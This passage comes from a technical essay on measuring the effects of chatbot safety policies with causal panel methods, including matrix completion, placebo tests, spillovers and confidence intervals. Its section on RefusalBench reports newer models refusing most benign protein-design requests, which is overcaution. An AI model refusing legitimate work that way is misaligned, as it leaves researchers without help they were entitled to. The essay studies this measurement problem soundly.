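in place of $Y_{it}(1)-Y_{it}(0)$. A placebo test can't reveal the error, because all of its cells are untreated and the detector finds the same share $d_0$ in each of them. More controls and more weeks don't help either.

The developer can find the error by having people grade a sample of answers from before and after the rollout, including answers that the detector passed. Dividing each recorded rate by the share of harmful answers that the detector finds gives 9/0.9 = 10 and 5/0.5 = 10, so the apparent effect disappears. A simple random sample would need to be large, since only about ten in 1,000 answers are harmful. Sampling risky requests more heavily, and weighting the results to correct for this, would reduce the number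 of answers people have to grade.

### Partial answers and silent refusals

If the outcome is the number of refusals, a stricter refusal rule changes it automatically, so the estimate mostly confirms that the rule is switched on. Newer safety training makes the count harder to interpret because it replaces some outright refusals with partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. The newer method also allows a general overview without operational details, and encourages the model to offer alternatives when it refuses.

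Suppose 100 users ask for something dangerous. Under the old policy, the chatbot refuses 80 and gives 20 harmful answers. Under the new policy, it refuses nobody, gives 85 users a safe overview, and gives 15 users harmful details. Harmful answers have fallen by a quarter, but if safety is measured with a refusal detector, it appears to fall from 80% to zero. The number of refusals can also stay the same while the answers improve. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that keeps the model's refusals but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

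Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran into this problem with AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time. About every two weeks, it asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Detecting GPT-5's refusals required an almost entirely new list of phrases, so the list written for GPT-4.1 would have missed many of them. The rates also exclude silent refusals, such as summarizing the text instead of repeating it, omitting the graphic parts, or stopping partway.

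Much of the gap between the two models may come from refusals in which the model said the text was too long. GPT-4.1 gave that reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. If those shares apply to the same rounds of testing, the rate of refusals for other reasons is about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues doubt the stated reason because GPT-4.1 often repeated longer pages, so it isn't clear that these refusals should be left out.

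AI Watchman also found changes that no company had announced. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. As with Grok's website, a developer that introduced a rule in its GPT-4.1 deployments that August and used GPT-5 deployments as controls could have mistaken this change for the effect of its rule.

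These percentages come from few pages, and the answers are partly random. The rise to 20% for abortion came from two pages. Dai and colleagues then sent GPT-4.1 a related page that it had not refused before, and it refused 75 times out of 100. GPT-4.1 repeated 5.6% of the pages in some rounds and refused them in others, a larger share than it refused in an average round. A developer tracking refusals with a fixed set of prompts therefore needs to send each prompt many times. Dai and colleagues estimate that one run a week for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 across their models, and that repeated runs could multiply this by a hundred.

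### Harm, refusal and usefulness as outcomes

A developer could avoid the trouble with detectors and still choose an outcome that rewards the wrong change. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about designing proteins, with five trials per prompt. The prompts come in 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target: a human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or a protein from a toxin or one of the most tightly regulated pathogens (dual-use). Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus refused these shares:

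| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompt moved the other way. Of the 23, 21 were benign and two were borderline. Refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes dual-use from benign prompts by subtracting the benign refusal rate from the dual-use rate, and this score fell from 0.67 to 0.23. If the outcome were the overall refusal rate, which rose by 16 points, the same change would look like a large gain in safety.

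The score counts refusing a vaccine researcher as a success, because the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose. Opus 4.7 may also have become better at resisting jailbreaks, but the test would not show this because it used plain requests. The result is good evidence that the change hindered legitimate users, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the change prevented.

Refusal rates can also hide large differences between models that seldom refuse. On dual-use prompts, DeepSeek R1 refused 0% of the time and Amazon Nova Pro 1.3%. Nova Pro complied fully 96% of the time, while R1 complied fully 59% of the time and gave partial answers with caveats 36% of the time. A partial answer might be a harmless overview or a usable protocol with a warning attached, so someone has to grade its content to find out which.

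For a safety policy, the main outcome should therefore be the harmful content that users actually receive, graded from the full answer by the same standard before and after the policy. Refusals and usefulness on legitimate requests then measure the policy's downsides. A count of harmful answers also ignores severity, so two deployments with the same count could differ widely in how dangerous those answers are. On prompts about biological risks, Yuan and colleagues found that 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5.

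Yuan and colleagues average usefulness over safe answers only, so changing the policy also changes which answers are averaged. If a new rule makes the least useful safe answers unsafe, average usefulness rises even though no answer has improved. The share of legitimate requests that get a safe and useful answer avoids this problem because its denominator is the same under both policies.

A policy can also distort a harm rate by changing its denominator. Suppose a deployment handles 1,000 requests a week and gives 10 harmful answers. A new rule refuses 100 harmless requests, and users retry each one once. The weekly total of harmful answers is still 10, but there are now 1,100 requests, so the rate falls from 10 to 9.1 per 1,000.

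### A policy that ships with a new model

OpenAI introduced its new safety training together with GPT-5, so comparing GPT-5 with o3 doesn't isolate the training. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two smaller models that were meant to differ only in their safety training:

| | Two models differing only in safety training | o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on openly malicious prompts | About the same | +10 points |
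| Share of answers that human raters judged safe | 87% to 90% | 85% to 90% |

If the controlled result carries over to GPT-5, the new training doesn't account for all 10 points on malicious prompts. Yuan and colleagues think stronger models learn the new behavior better, so the result may not carry over completely. In the controlled pair, the training did improve safety on dual-use prompts and make answers more useful.

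If the new policy and the new model reach the same deployments in the same week, the developer can't separate their effects. Including the model version as a known characteristic doesn't help, because the version and the policy have the same entry in every cell. The developer needs some deployments that get the new model but keep the old policy. Suppose these go from 10 harmful answers per 1,000 to 7, while deployments that get both changes go from 10 to 6. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, the new model prevented three harmful answers per 1,000 and the new policy prevented one. The policy's effect could be different on the old model.

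Filters outside the model cause the same difficulty. Of the 2,223 refusals that Weidener and colleagues recorded from Anthropic's models, 99.8% cited safety policy, which suggests that the refusals came from a few standard templates. The researchers therefore attribute them to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters. A developer should record the versions of the model, each filter and the system prompt.

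### What the effect of a single refusal can show

Kireyev compares near-identical prompts, some of which were refused and others answered by chance. Both groups of users had the same model, so bundled model changes don't confound the comparison. It gives the effect of a refusal on whether a user continues, provided that the groups don't differ in any other way after accounting for the prompt's content and risk.

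This is closer to what Fresh and Shin call a feature effect than to a policy effect. A refusal policy changes which prompts the model refuses, and the method has little to compare when a model almost always or almost never refuses a prompt. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and Kireyev had to exclude it from the main results because too few of its refusals were random.

The estimates also depend on the wording of the refusal and on the users. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. For GPT-4o, refusals lowered it by 7.6 points among general users and by 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts. A developer that lengthens its refusals while tightening its rule therefore can't calculate the effect by multiplying the number of extra refusals by an old estimate.

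Whether a user continues the conversation is also a poor measure of satisfaction. In Kireyev's sample of risky GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Of all messages after a refusal, 41% were empty, which made the model answer again, often with the content it had just refused to give. A developer that grades only the first answer in such a conversation would record a successful refusal and miss the harmful answer that grading the whole conversation would catch.

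### Requests that move to another deployment

Kireyev's users retried in the same conversation. Other users may try a different product, so a policy can also affect the control deployments. Suppose 10 treated and 40 control deployments each give 100 harmful answers a week. The policy cuts this to 60 at each treated deployment, displacing 400 requests in total. Half of these get harmful answers from the control deployments, adding 200 a week there, or 5 per deployment.

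| | Before | After | Change per deployment | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 treated deployments | 100 | 60 | −40 | −400 |
| 40 control deployments | 100 | 105 | +5 | +200 |
| All 50 | | | | −200 |

The controls now record 105, so matrix completion fills in 105 for the treated deployments. The estimated effect is 60 − 105 = −45 per treated deployment, or −450 in total, but the true net change is −200. The fit doesn't reveal the error, because every row of the completed table is identical and the table has rank 1. Even if the developer knew that the right value was 100, they would report −400, which is still twice the net change because it leaves out the harm at the controls.

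Mealli and Viviens (2025) prove in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* that, if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy, difference-in-differences estimates the average effect on the treated minus the average spillover onto the controls. Here that is −40 − 5 = −45. The policy looks better as more requests succeed elsewhere. If all 400 succeeded, the controls would rise to 110 and the total estimate would be −500, even though the policy had prevented no harm.

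Mealli and Viviens apply this to a famous study of New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage increase, which used restaurants in neighboring Pennsylvania as controls. Employment per restaurant rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, so the estimated effect was +2.75. Most of this comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If the wage increase drew workers across the border, it caused some of that fall, and the estimate overstates the gain in New Jersey.

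A staggered rollout makes the error grow. Keep the same assumptions, including that half of the displaced requests succeed at whichever controls remain:

| Treated | Controls | Weekly harm per control | Estimated effect per treated deployment | Estimated total | True net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 105 | −45 | −450 | −200 |
| 20 | 30 | 113 | −53 | −1,067 | −400 |
| 30 | 20 | 130 | −70 | −2,100 | −600 |
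| 40 | 10 | 180 | −120 | −4,800 | −800 |

In the last row, the method estimates that the policy prevented 4,800 harmful answers a week at deployments that had never produced more than 4,000. Less extreme growth could have other causes, such as later adopters benefiting more from the policy. But if the estimated effect on the first ten deployments jumps each time another wave adopts the policy, displaced requests are a likely explanation.

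Spillovers can also cause the method to underestimate a policy's benefit. If refusals discourage some attackers from using any of the company's products, harm falls in the control deployments as well.

### How to detect displaced requests

Adding more control deployments doesn't solve the problem. *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference* (Wei, 2026) shows that comparing a treated unit with different mixtures of controls can reveal differences between the controls' spillovers, but cannot reveal a shift common to all of them. For example, an estimate of −45 is consistent with an effect of −40 and a common spillover of +5, or with an effect of −30 and a common spillover of +15.

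Wei addresses this by adding limits from outside the panel. In the example, the developer might assume that the policy doesn't reduce harm at the controls, and that the extra harmful answers there can't exceed the number prevented at the treated deployments. The average spillover is then between 0 and 9, and the net change is between −450 and 0. The developer learns that the policy didn't increase total harm, but can't tell whether the policy reduced it. Even this conclusion assumes that each displaced request succeeds at most once, but a persistent user might get the same harmful answer from three chatbots.

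Such limits may not determine whether an effect is positive or negative. Wei reexamines an Arizona law that requires employers to verify their workers' legal status. The law may have led migrants to move to the comparison states. An earlier study estimated that it lowered the target group's share of the population by 1.5 percentage points. After allowing for spillovers, Wei can rule out neither that estimate nor an effect of zero.

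Another option is to forecast each unit's outcome from its own past instead of using controls, as Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026) propose in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*. One of their examples is car theft in Buenos Aires after police began guarding some blocks in 1994. Thieves may have moved to nearby blocks, or the guards may have deterred theft there too, so it is hard to know which blocks were unaffected. In the chatbot example, a forecast of 100 for every deployment correctly gives −40, +5 and a net change of −200. But if a new jailbreak adds 5 harmful answers everywhere in the same week, the forecasts give −35 and +10, and the developer concludes that the policy increased total harm by 50.

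Controls that may be affected by the policy are still useful if they are grouped by exposure. A study of COVID-19 lockdowns in Chile, *Accounting for spillover when using the augmented synthetic control method* (2025), does this to estimate the direct and spillover effects separately. A developer could separate the consumer chatbots that a refused user might try next from products such as an internal coding assistant. If harm rises after the rollout only at the consumer chatbots, displaced requests may be the reason. But those chatbots are also the best controls in other respects. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) makes the same point about neighboring regions, which analysts choose because they resemble the treated region. The coding assistant may be free of spillovers, but it is a weaker control because it responds less to jailbreaks.

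A better design assigns the policy to whole groups of deployments that share users. Suppose there are five regions with ten deployments each, and users switch only within their region. The developer randomly chooses some regions where nobody gets the policy, some where half of the deployments do, and some where all of them do. With the same numbers as before, the weekly totals are:

| Share of the region's deployments treated | Treated | Controls | Region total |
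|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| Half | 5 × 60 | 5 × 120 | 900 |
| All | 10 × 60 | | 600 |

Comparing region totals directly gives the net change, which is −100 when half of the deployments have the policy and −400 when all do. Full adoption is four times as effective because displaced users can't move to a deployment in the region without the policy. Comparing treated and control deployments within the half-treated region would give −60 per treated deployment, or −300 in total. But the panel of region totals has only five rows, far too few for matrix completion.

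The most direct evidence is in the developer's own logs. If users have one account across products, the developer can count how many people make a similar request at a control deployment soon after a refusal at a treated one, and how many of them succeed. Some would have tried both products anyway, so the developer needs to compare the count with the weeks before the rollout. In the example, this comparison would show about 200 extra harmful answers at control deployments. Correcting for the average spillover of +5 changes the estimate from −45 to −40 per treated deployment, or from −450 to −400 in total, and adding the 200 extra harmful answers gives a net effect of −200. Even this corrected figure covers only the developer's own products, because the logs don't include requests that users take to another company's chatbot.

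## Checking the estimate and stating its uncertainty

Even with an accurate detector and no displaced requests, a developer doesn't know how far the 100 filled-in outcomes are from the truth. It can get some idea by hiding some untreated cells, running the estimator, and comparing the estimates with the rates recorded for those cells.

### Hiding a block instead of scattered cells

Cross-validation usually hides cells at random, which can make a poor estimator look good. Suppose the ten consumer chatbots that adopted the policy share a weekly swing of 3 harmful answers per 1,000, up or down, that no other product has. If the developer hides scattered cells, the estimator can infer the swing from the other chatbots' rates in the same week, so its estimates look accurate. In the real gap, the rates are missing for all ten chatbots at once, and the typical error is about 3 per 1,000. Ben-Michael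 and Feller raise the same objection to Athey and colleagues' cross-validation, which ignores the pattern of missing cells.

A more relevant test is to hide a block of ten deployments by ten weeks. In the running example, the developer can hide ten of the controls in weeks 41 to 50, which tests the method on the weeks it must estimate but not on the adopting deployments. The developer can also hide the ten adopting deployments in weeks 31 to 40, which tests the method on those deployments but in earlier weeks. Only this second test would reveal the problem with the weekly swing.

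*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of their earlier paper, recommends hiding cells that resemble the real target, such as those in the same row or column or those with a similar pattern of observed cells around them. It still calls the procedure a heuristic, because errors on observed cells are a biased guide to errors on missing ones when adoption depends on the outcomes. If the developer treated its riskiest products first, its controls are safer products, and the errors on them will probably be smaller than the errors on the missing cells.

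For the effect on the treated, the average error over the hidden block matters more than the error in a typical cell. An estimator that is too low by 0.5 harmful answers per 1,000 in every cell distorts the estimated effect more than one that is off by 2 in random directions, because random errors mostly cancel in the average. With 2,000 conversations per cell, chance variation moves the average of 100 hidden cells by about 0.22. A block error of 0.3 could therefore easily be chance, but an error of 1 would be as large as the policy's true effect in the jailbreak example.

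### Pretending that the policy began earlier

Hiding the adopting deployments' last weeks before the rollout, as if the policy had already started, gives a placebo test. The estimated effect in those weeks should be close to zero unless people anticipated the policy. If the rollout is staggered, the false start dates should be too, as in some of the placebo tests in *Retrospective causal inference via matrix completion* (2021).

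Many analysts check the estimate only by plotting the gap between the recorded and fitted outcomes before the policy. Ben-Michael and Feller warn that for matrix completion a gap near zero may reflect overfitting, since the estimator was fitted to those same outcomes. Backdating avoids this by leaving the outcomes used for the check out of the fit.

Liu, Wang and Xu (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference*, simulated a panel of 200 units over 35 periods with two factors, where the chance of treatment depended on the factors. Matrix completion fitted the periods before treatment well. But when they hid the last three of those periods, it estimated a placebo effect significantly different from zero. Its estimates of the real effect were also too high. A model with a fixed number of factors, like the one that generated the data, passed the placebo test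 and came very close to the true effect.

Passing such a test is weak evidence against bias if the panel is small. With ten deployments and three hidden weeks, chance variation in the hidden cells has a standard deviation of about 0.4 harmful answers per 1,000, so the test would often miss a bias of 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore also use an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the bias is large, and passing means rejecting it. Suppose the developer will tolerate a bias of up to 0.5 and hides ten weeks. At the usual 5% level, the placebo estimate would have to be within about 0.13 of zero to pass, even if noise in the hidden cells were the only source of error.

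Liu and colleagues' default tolerance is 0.36 standard deviations of the outcome, calculated after removing unit and period effects. In the running example that is at least 0.8, nearly as large as the effect the developer hopes to detect. They acknowledge that this can be too lenient for small effects, and recommend registering a tolerance before analyzing the data.

Matrix completion met this equivalence standard in their simulation when they hid one period at a time, but not when they hid three together. The hidden stretch should therefore be about as long as the real gap, as far as the data allow. Hiding ten of the forty earlier weeks leaves thirty for the fit.

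The developer should also look at each hidden week separately. In the earlier example of choosing the ten deployments with the worst rates in week 40, a backdated test would show a false effect of +3.8 in that week and about zero in the others. The average over ten weeks would be only 0.38, which is easy to dismiss as chance.

### Varying the rank and the penalty

In the jailbreak example, the estimated effect is −3 when the penalty is large enough to remove every factor, and −1 when the model captures the jailbreak. Reporting only one of these estimates would hide a threefold difference, so the developer should repeat the estimate over a range of penalties, and over several ranks if the method fixes the rank.

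Some settings deserve more weight than others, and block holdouts can narrow the range. In *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, Owen and Perry (2009) choose the rank by leaving out a set of rows and a set of columns together and predicting the cells where they cross. Small holdouts tend to select too many factors and large ones too few. *Robust Rank Estimation for Noisy Matrices* (2025) notes that blocks give a more reliable rank than single cells in large tables, but that trying every block takes much more computation. There are about 850 million ways to choose ten of 40 controls, so a developer would try a few hundred at random.

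When Agarwal and colleagues tune their method, they pick the simplest setting whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. A developer could instead keep every setting within that distance and report the smallest and largest effects they produce. This range reflects only the choice of model. It isn't a confidence interval, because chance variation in the data could move all the estimates together.

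Two methods can also agree because they have reduced to the same model, in which case their agreement is not evidence for either estimate. Liu and colleagues applied matrix completion to naturalization rates in 1,211 Swiss municipalities over 19 years. Cross-validation chose a penalty that removed every factor, so the estimate was identical to the one from a model with only unit and period effects.

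### Singular values of the control block

The controls' outcomes before the rollout form a complete 40-by-40 table. The developer should remove the deployments' levels and the weekly shifts from it, then compute its singular values, which show the most patterns the developer could hope to use. With 2,000 conversations per cell, chance alone produces singular values of up to about 28, so only clearly larger values are good evidence of a shared pattern.

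A real pattern raises a singular value above that level only if it typically changes a cell by more than about 0.35 harmful answers per 1,000. Weaker patterns may exist, but they can't be distinguished from noise, and the estimate will not account for them if they grow after the rollout.

Real panels often have no clear gap between large and small singular values. In a panel of violent crime rates in US states, Ben-Michael and Feller find that the largest singular value of the estimated table is 100 to 10,000 times the smallest, depending on the penalty. One or two factors explain most of the variation, but many others together explain a small, non-negligible part. If the developer's panel looks like this, the choice of rank is partly arbitrary, so the range of estimates matters more than any single estimate.

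The developer should then compare the other blocks with this one. If the controls' early outcomes can't reproduce an adopting deployment's early outcomes, that deployment may have a weakness that no control shares. Agarwal and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this condition directly, because the loadings are unobserved, but a large error in this fit is a warning. A strong pattern that appears in the controls' later weeks but not their earlier ones suggests a new factor, whose effect on the adopting deployments is unknown.

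### Right-to-carry laws

Ben-Michael and Feller describe the distance between a method's theory and its practical use as a "last mile problem". They illustrate it with laws that let people carry concealed firearms in public. Their panel covers violent crime in US states from 1977 to 2014, and includes 44 states with at least eight years of data before adoption. They ran four estimators on the raw crime rates, then again after subtracting state and year effects. The table shows the estimated change in violent crimes per 100,000 people:

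| Estimator | Raw rates | State and year effects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion on the whole table | +205 | −8.5 |
| Choi and Yuan's matrix completion | +136 | −10.1 |
| Synthetic control | +11.3 | +23 |
| Xu's factor model | +3.9 | +32 |

On the raw rates, both versions of matrix completion had gaps close to zero before adoption, so they passed the most common visual check. But their estimates are implausibly large, because the difference between a state's highest and lowest crime rates over the 37 years averages only 342. A likely cause is that the penalty shrank the states' levels, which makes any policy appear to raise crime.

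Removing the state and year effects brings the estimates much closer together, but some still imply that the laws raised crime and others that they lowered it. The 95% interval for synthetic control, from −48 to 116, includes all four of the adjusted estimates. A developer in this position would have to report that it doesn't know the direction of the effect.

Besides backdating and removing these effects first, Ben-Michael and Feller suggest averaging the treated units before filling in their outcomes when the target is the average effect. For ten chatbots that adopt the policy together, this cuts the chance variation in a weekly rate from 2.2 to 0.7 harmful answers per 1,000. In a staggered rollout, they prefer to average over deployments that have had the policy for the same number of weeks, because an average for a given calendar week mixes new and old adopters. They also want standard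 errors that allow some units to be noisier than others, and a simple, effective way to choose the penalty, which they think the field still lacks.

### A test that shifts the errors in time

Suppose the estimate passes these checks and equals −1. The developer still needs to know whether chance could have produced it. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, propose a test that works with matrix completion and many other estimators. For the running example, the steps are:

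1. Average the ten adopting deployments into one row.
2. Assume an effect for each week after the rollout, such as zero, and subtract it from the recorded outcomes. The table now has no gaps.
3. Fit the model to all 50 weeks and compute the errors in the averaged row.
4. Add up the absolute errors in weeks 41 to 50.
5. Shift the whole series of errors by one week, moving the last error to the front, and add up the errors now in positions 41 to 50. Repeat for every possible shift.

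The p-value is the share of the 50 arrangements, including the original one, whose sum is at least as large as the original sum. The errors in the last ten weeks should look like those in any other stretch if the assumed effect is right, and should be unusually large if it is wrong. To get an interval for a single week, the developer repeats the test on the weeks before the rollout plus that week, and keeps every assumed effect that the test doesn't reject.

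Fitting the model with the assumed effect already subtracted is essential. When Chernozhukov and colleagues did this in simulations with 50 controls and only 19 earlier periods, the test rejected true hypotheses about as often as it should. When they fitted the model to the earlier periods alone, the test rejected too many, and even 99 earlier periods didn't fully solve the problem.

The test requires errors that behave the same way throughout the panel, with only weak dependence between distant weeks. It also requires either an accurate estimator or errors that are interchangeable across weeks. If the errors are interchangeable, the p-value is valid even if the model is wrong. The policy must also leave the distribution of the errors unchanged. Counts of harmful answers violate this condition, because a policy that lowers the expected count also lowers its chance variation. The test of no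 effect remains valid, since under that hypothesis the policy changes nothing, but intervals for other effects will probably be too wide.

A test of the average effect over all ten treated weeks has a more serious limit, because it can never reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, however large the effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues divide the panel into stretches as long as the treated period. Here that gives five stretches of ten weeks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5. With 40 earlier weeks and only two treated weeks, there would be 21 stretches and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.048.

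*Data-driven model selection within the matrix completion method* (Heiniger, 2024) proves that the approach is valid for any pattern of adoption, including a staggered one. Heiniger also warns that if the true effect isn't zero, the fit used for the p-value gives a biased estimate of it, because the model absorbs part of the effect. The developer therefore needs a separate fit, which excludes the treated outcomes, to estimate the effect.

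### Permuting the deployments

In permutation inference, the analyst reassigns the policy to a different group of deployments, leaves the weeks in order, and estimates the effect again. Repeating this shows how often a false assignment gives an estimate as large as the real assignment does.

A permutation test works best when the developer chose at random which deployments got the policy. If it chose five of its ten consumer chatbots this way, there were 252 equally likely choices, and the test recomputes the estimated effect for each. If the estimate for the actual choice is larger than all the others, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The test needs no assumption about the matrix's rank or the noise.

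Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that the argument is no longer exactly justified when assignment isn't random. Suppose the developer treated its ten most exposed chatbots, whose rates are hard to predict, and the controls are coding assistants with steady rates. False assignments among the coding assistants will give small errors, so an ordinary error for the chatbots will look like a significant effect. The comparison still usefully describes how well the estimator works on controls, but its p-value could be far too small.

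### Intervals for single cells

A developer may want to know whether the policy worked on one product in one week. Yan and Wainwright (2024), in *Entrywise Inference for Missing Panel Data*, give an interval for each missing cell. Their estimator fills the missing block from the other three, much like the method of Bai and Ng, and handles a staggered rollout by reducing it to a separate block problem for each group of cells. With a single factor, the variance of the error for deployment $i$ in week $t$ is approximately

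$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{u_i^2}{\sum_{\text{controls}}u_j^2}+\frac{v_t^2}{\sum_{\text{before}}v_s^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $u$ are the loadings and $v$ the factor values. The first fraction comes from noise in the controls' outcomes in week $t$, and the second from noise in the deployment's own earlier weeks.

If all loadings are equal and the factor is constant, both fractions are 1/40. The error then has a standard deviation of 0.5 harmful answers per 1,000, and the 95% interval is about ±1. If the deployment responds to the factor twice as strongly as the controls do, and the factor triples after the rollout, the fractions become 4/40 and 9/40, and the interval widens to ±2.5. The estimate is therefore least certain for deployments that respond strongly to the factor, during periods when the factor is high.

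Yan and Wainwright prove that these intervals are essentially as narrow as possible, even compared with those from a method given every other deployment's loadings and every other week's factor values. But they assume that the analyst knows the rank, the noise is independent with equal variance in every cell, and the control block before the rollout contains every factor. Harmful-answer rates will usually have unequal variances, because deployments differ in traffic and risk. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by estimating a separate noise variance for each cell.

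The theory also requires a larger panel than most developers have. One of its conditions limits how far the true coverage can be from 95%. With 40 controls, a rank of 5 and the unstated constants set to 1, that limit is 76 percentage points, so the true coverage could be as low as 19%. Yan and Wainwright's simulations agree well with their formula, but on tables of 500 by 500.

Weak factors can also badly bias the standard intervals from factor models, as Armstrong, Weidner and Zeleneev (2022) show in *Robust Estimation and Inference in Panels with Interactive Fixed Effects*. They propose wider intervals that allow for the remaining bias.

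Resampling is a simpler alternative. The bootstrap re-estimates the effect on many artificial samples, and *Confidence Intervals of Treatment Effects in Panel Data Models* (2022) applies it to Bai and Ng's estimator. Liu and colleagues resample whole units and find that this works well with about 50 units and 20 periods. When few units are treated, they recommend the jackknife, which leaves out one unit at a time.

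None of these intervals gives a precise estimate of the effect in a single cell. Yan and Wainwright's interval covers the average rate that a deployment would have had in that week, but the recorded rate also varies by chance, by about ±4.4. For this reason, Ben-Michael and Feller consider useful bounds on individual effects impossible and the average effect a more attractive target.

### Rare harms

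The most serious harms are also the rarest, so averaging matters even more for them. Suppose each treated cell would average 2 incidents without the policy and 1 with it. If incidents occur independently, a cell would have one incident or none 41% of the time even without the policy, so a single low count provides almost no evidence about the policy's effect.

Over 100 treated cells, the developer would expect 200 incidents without the policy, with a standard deviation from chance alone of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. With the policy it expects 100, a fall of about seven standard deviations, which would be obvious. A fall of 20% would usually be detectable too, but a fall of 10% would not.

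These figures assume that incidents are independent. If each attacker who gets through obtains ten harmful answers, 200 incidents come from about 20 attackers, and the spread rises from 14 to 45. The halving would then be just over twice the spread.

They also assume that the developer knows the figure of 200, but the developer has to estimate it. In the simplest case, with one constant factor and equal loadings, the error in each estimated cell is about 0.32 incidents. If these errors were independent, their total over 100 cells would have a spread of about 3. But noise in the controls in week 41 shifts the estimates for all ten treated deployments in the same direction, and noise in one deployment's early weeks shifts all ten of its later estimates. The spread of the total is therefore about 10. Agarwal and colleagues give the general rule, which is to add up each recorded outcome's influence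 on all the estimates and then square the sum.

The two sources of error together give a spread of about 17, so the halving is still clear. But treating more deployments helps less than it seems to. With 40 treated deployments and the same 40 controls, there are four times as many treated cells. The chance spread doubles to 28, while the estimation error more than triples, to about 32.

A factor the model misses entirely is worse, because its error doesn't average out at all. If an unmodeled jailbreak adds 0.5 incidents to every treated cell, the estimated total is 50 too low over 100 cells and 500 too low over 1,000. The spread due to chance over 1,000 cells is only 45, so a larger rollout would make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

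### Failures that earlier data can't reveal

Holdouts and placebo tests use only cells where the policy was not in force, so they can't detect a problem that starts with the policy. An estimator could pass all of them even if the detector misses more harmful answers under the new rule, displaced requests raise the controls' rates, a model update reaches only the adopting deployments in week 41, or an attack appears for the first time.

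The analyst also can't learn from past data why the developer chose those deployments. Agarwal and colleagues call the assumption that adoption doesn't depend on the noise fundamentally untestable. A backdated test may detect a choice based on a chance rise in harm last month, but not one based on private knowledge of the future. Suppose a team adopts the policy because its marketing campaign in week 41 will bring in riskier users. The campaign would have raised the chatbot's rate from 10 to 12 harmful answers per 1,000, but the policy holds it to 11. The estimator fills in 10 as the rate without the policy, so the policy appears to have increased harm by 1 per 1,000 when it actually reduced harm by 1. The analyst would learn of the campaign only from a written record of the team's reasons, made before the rollout.
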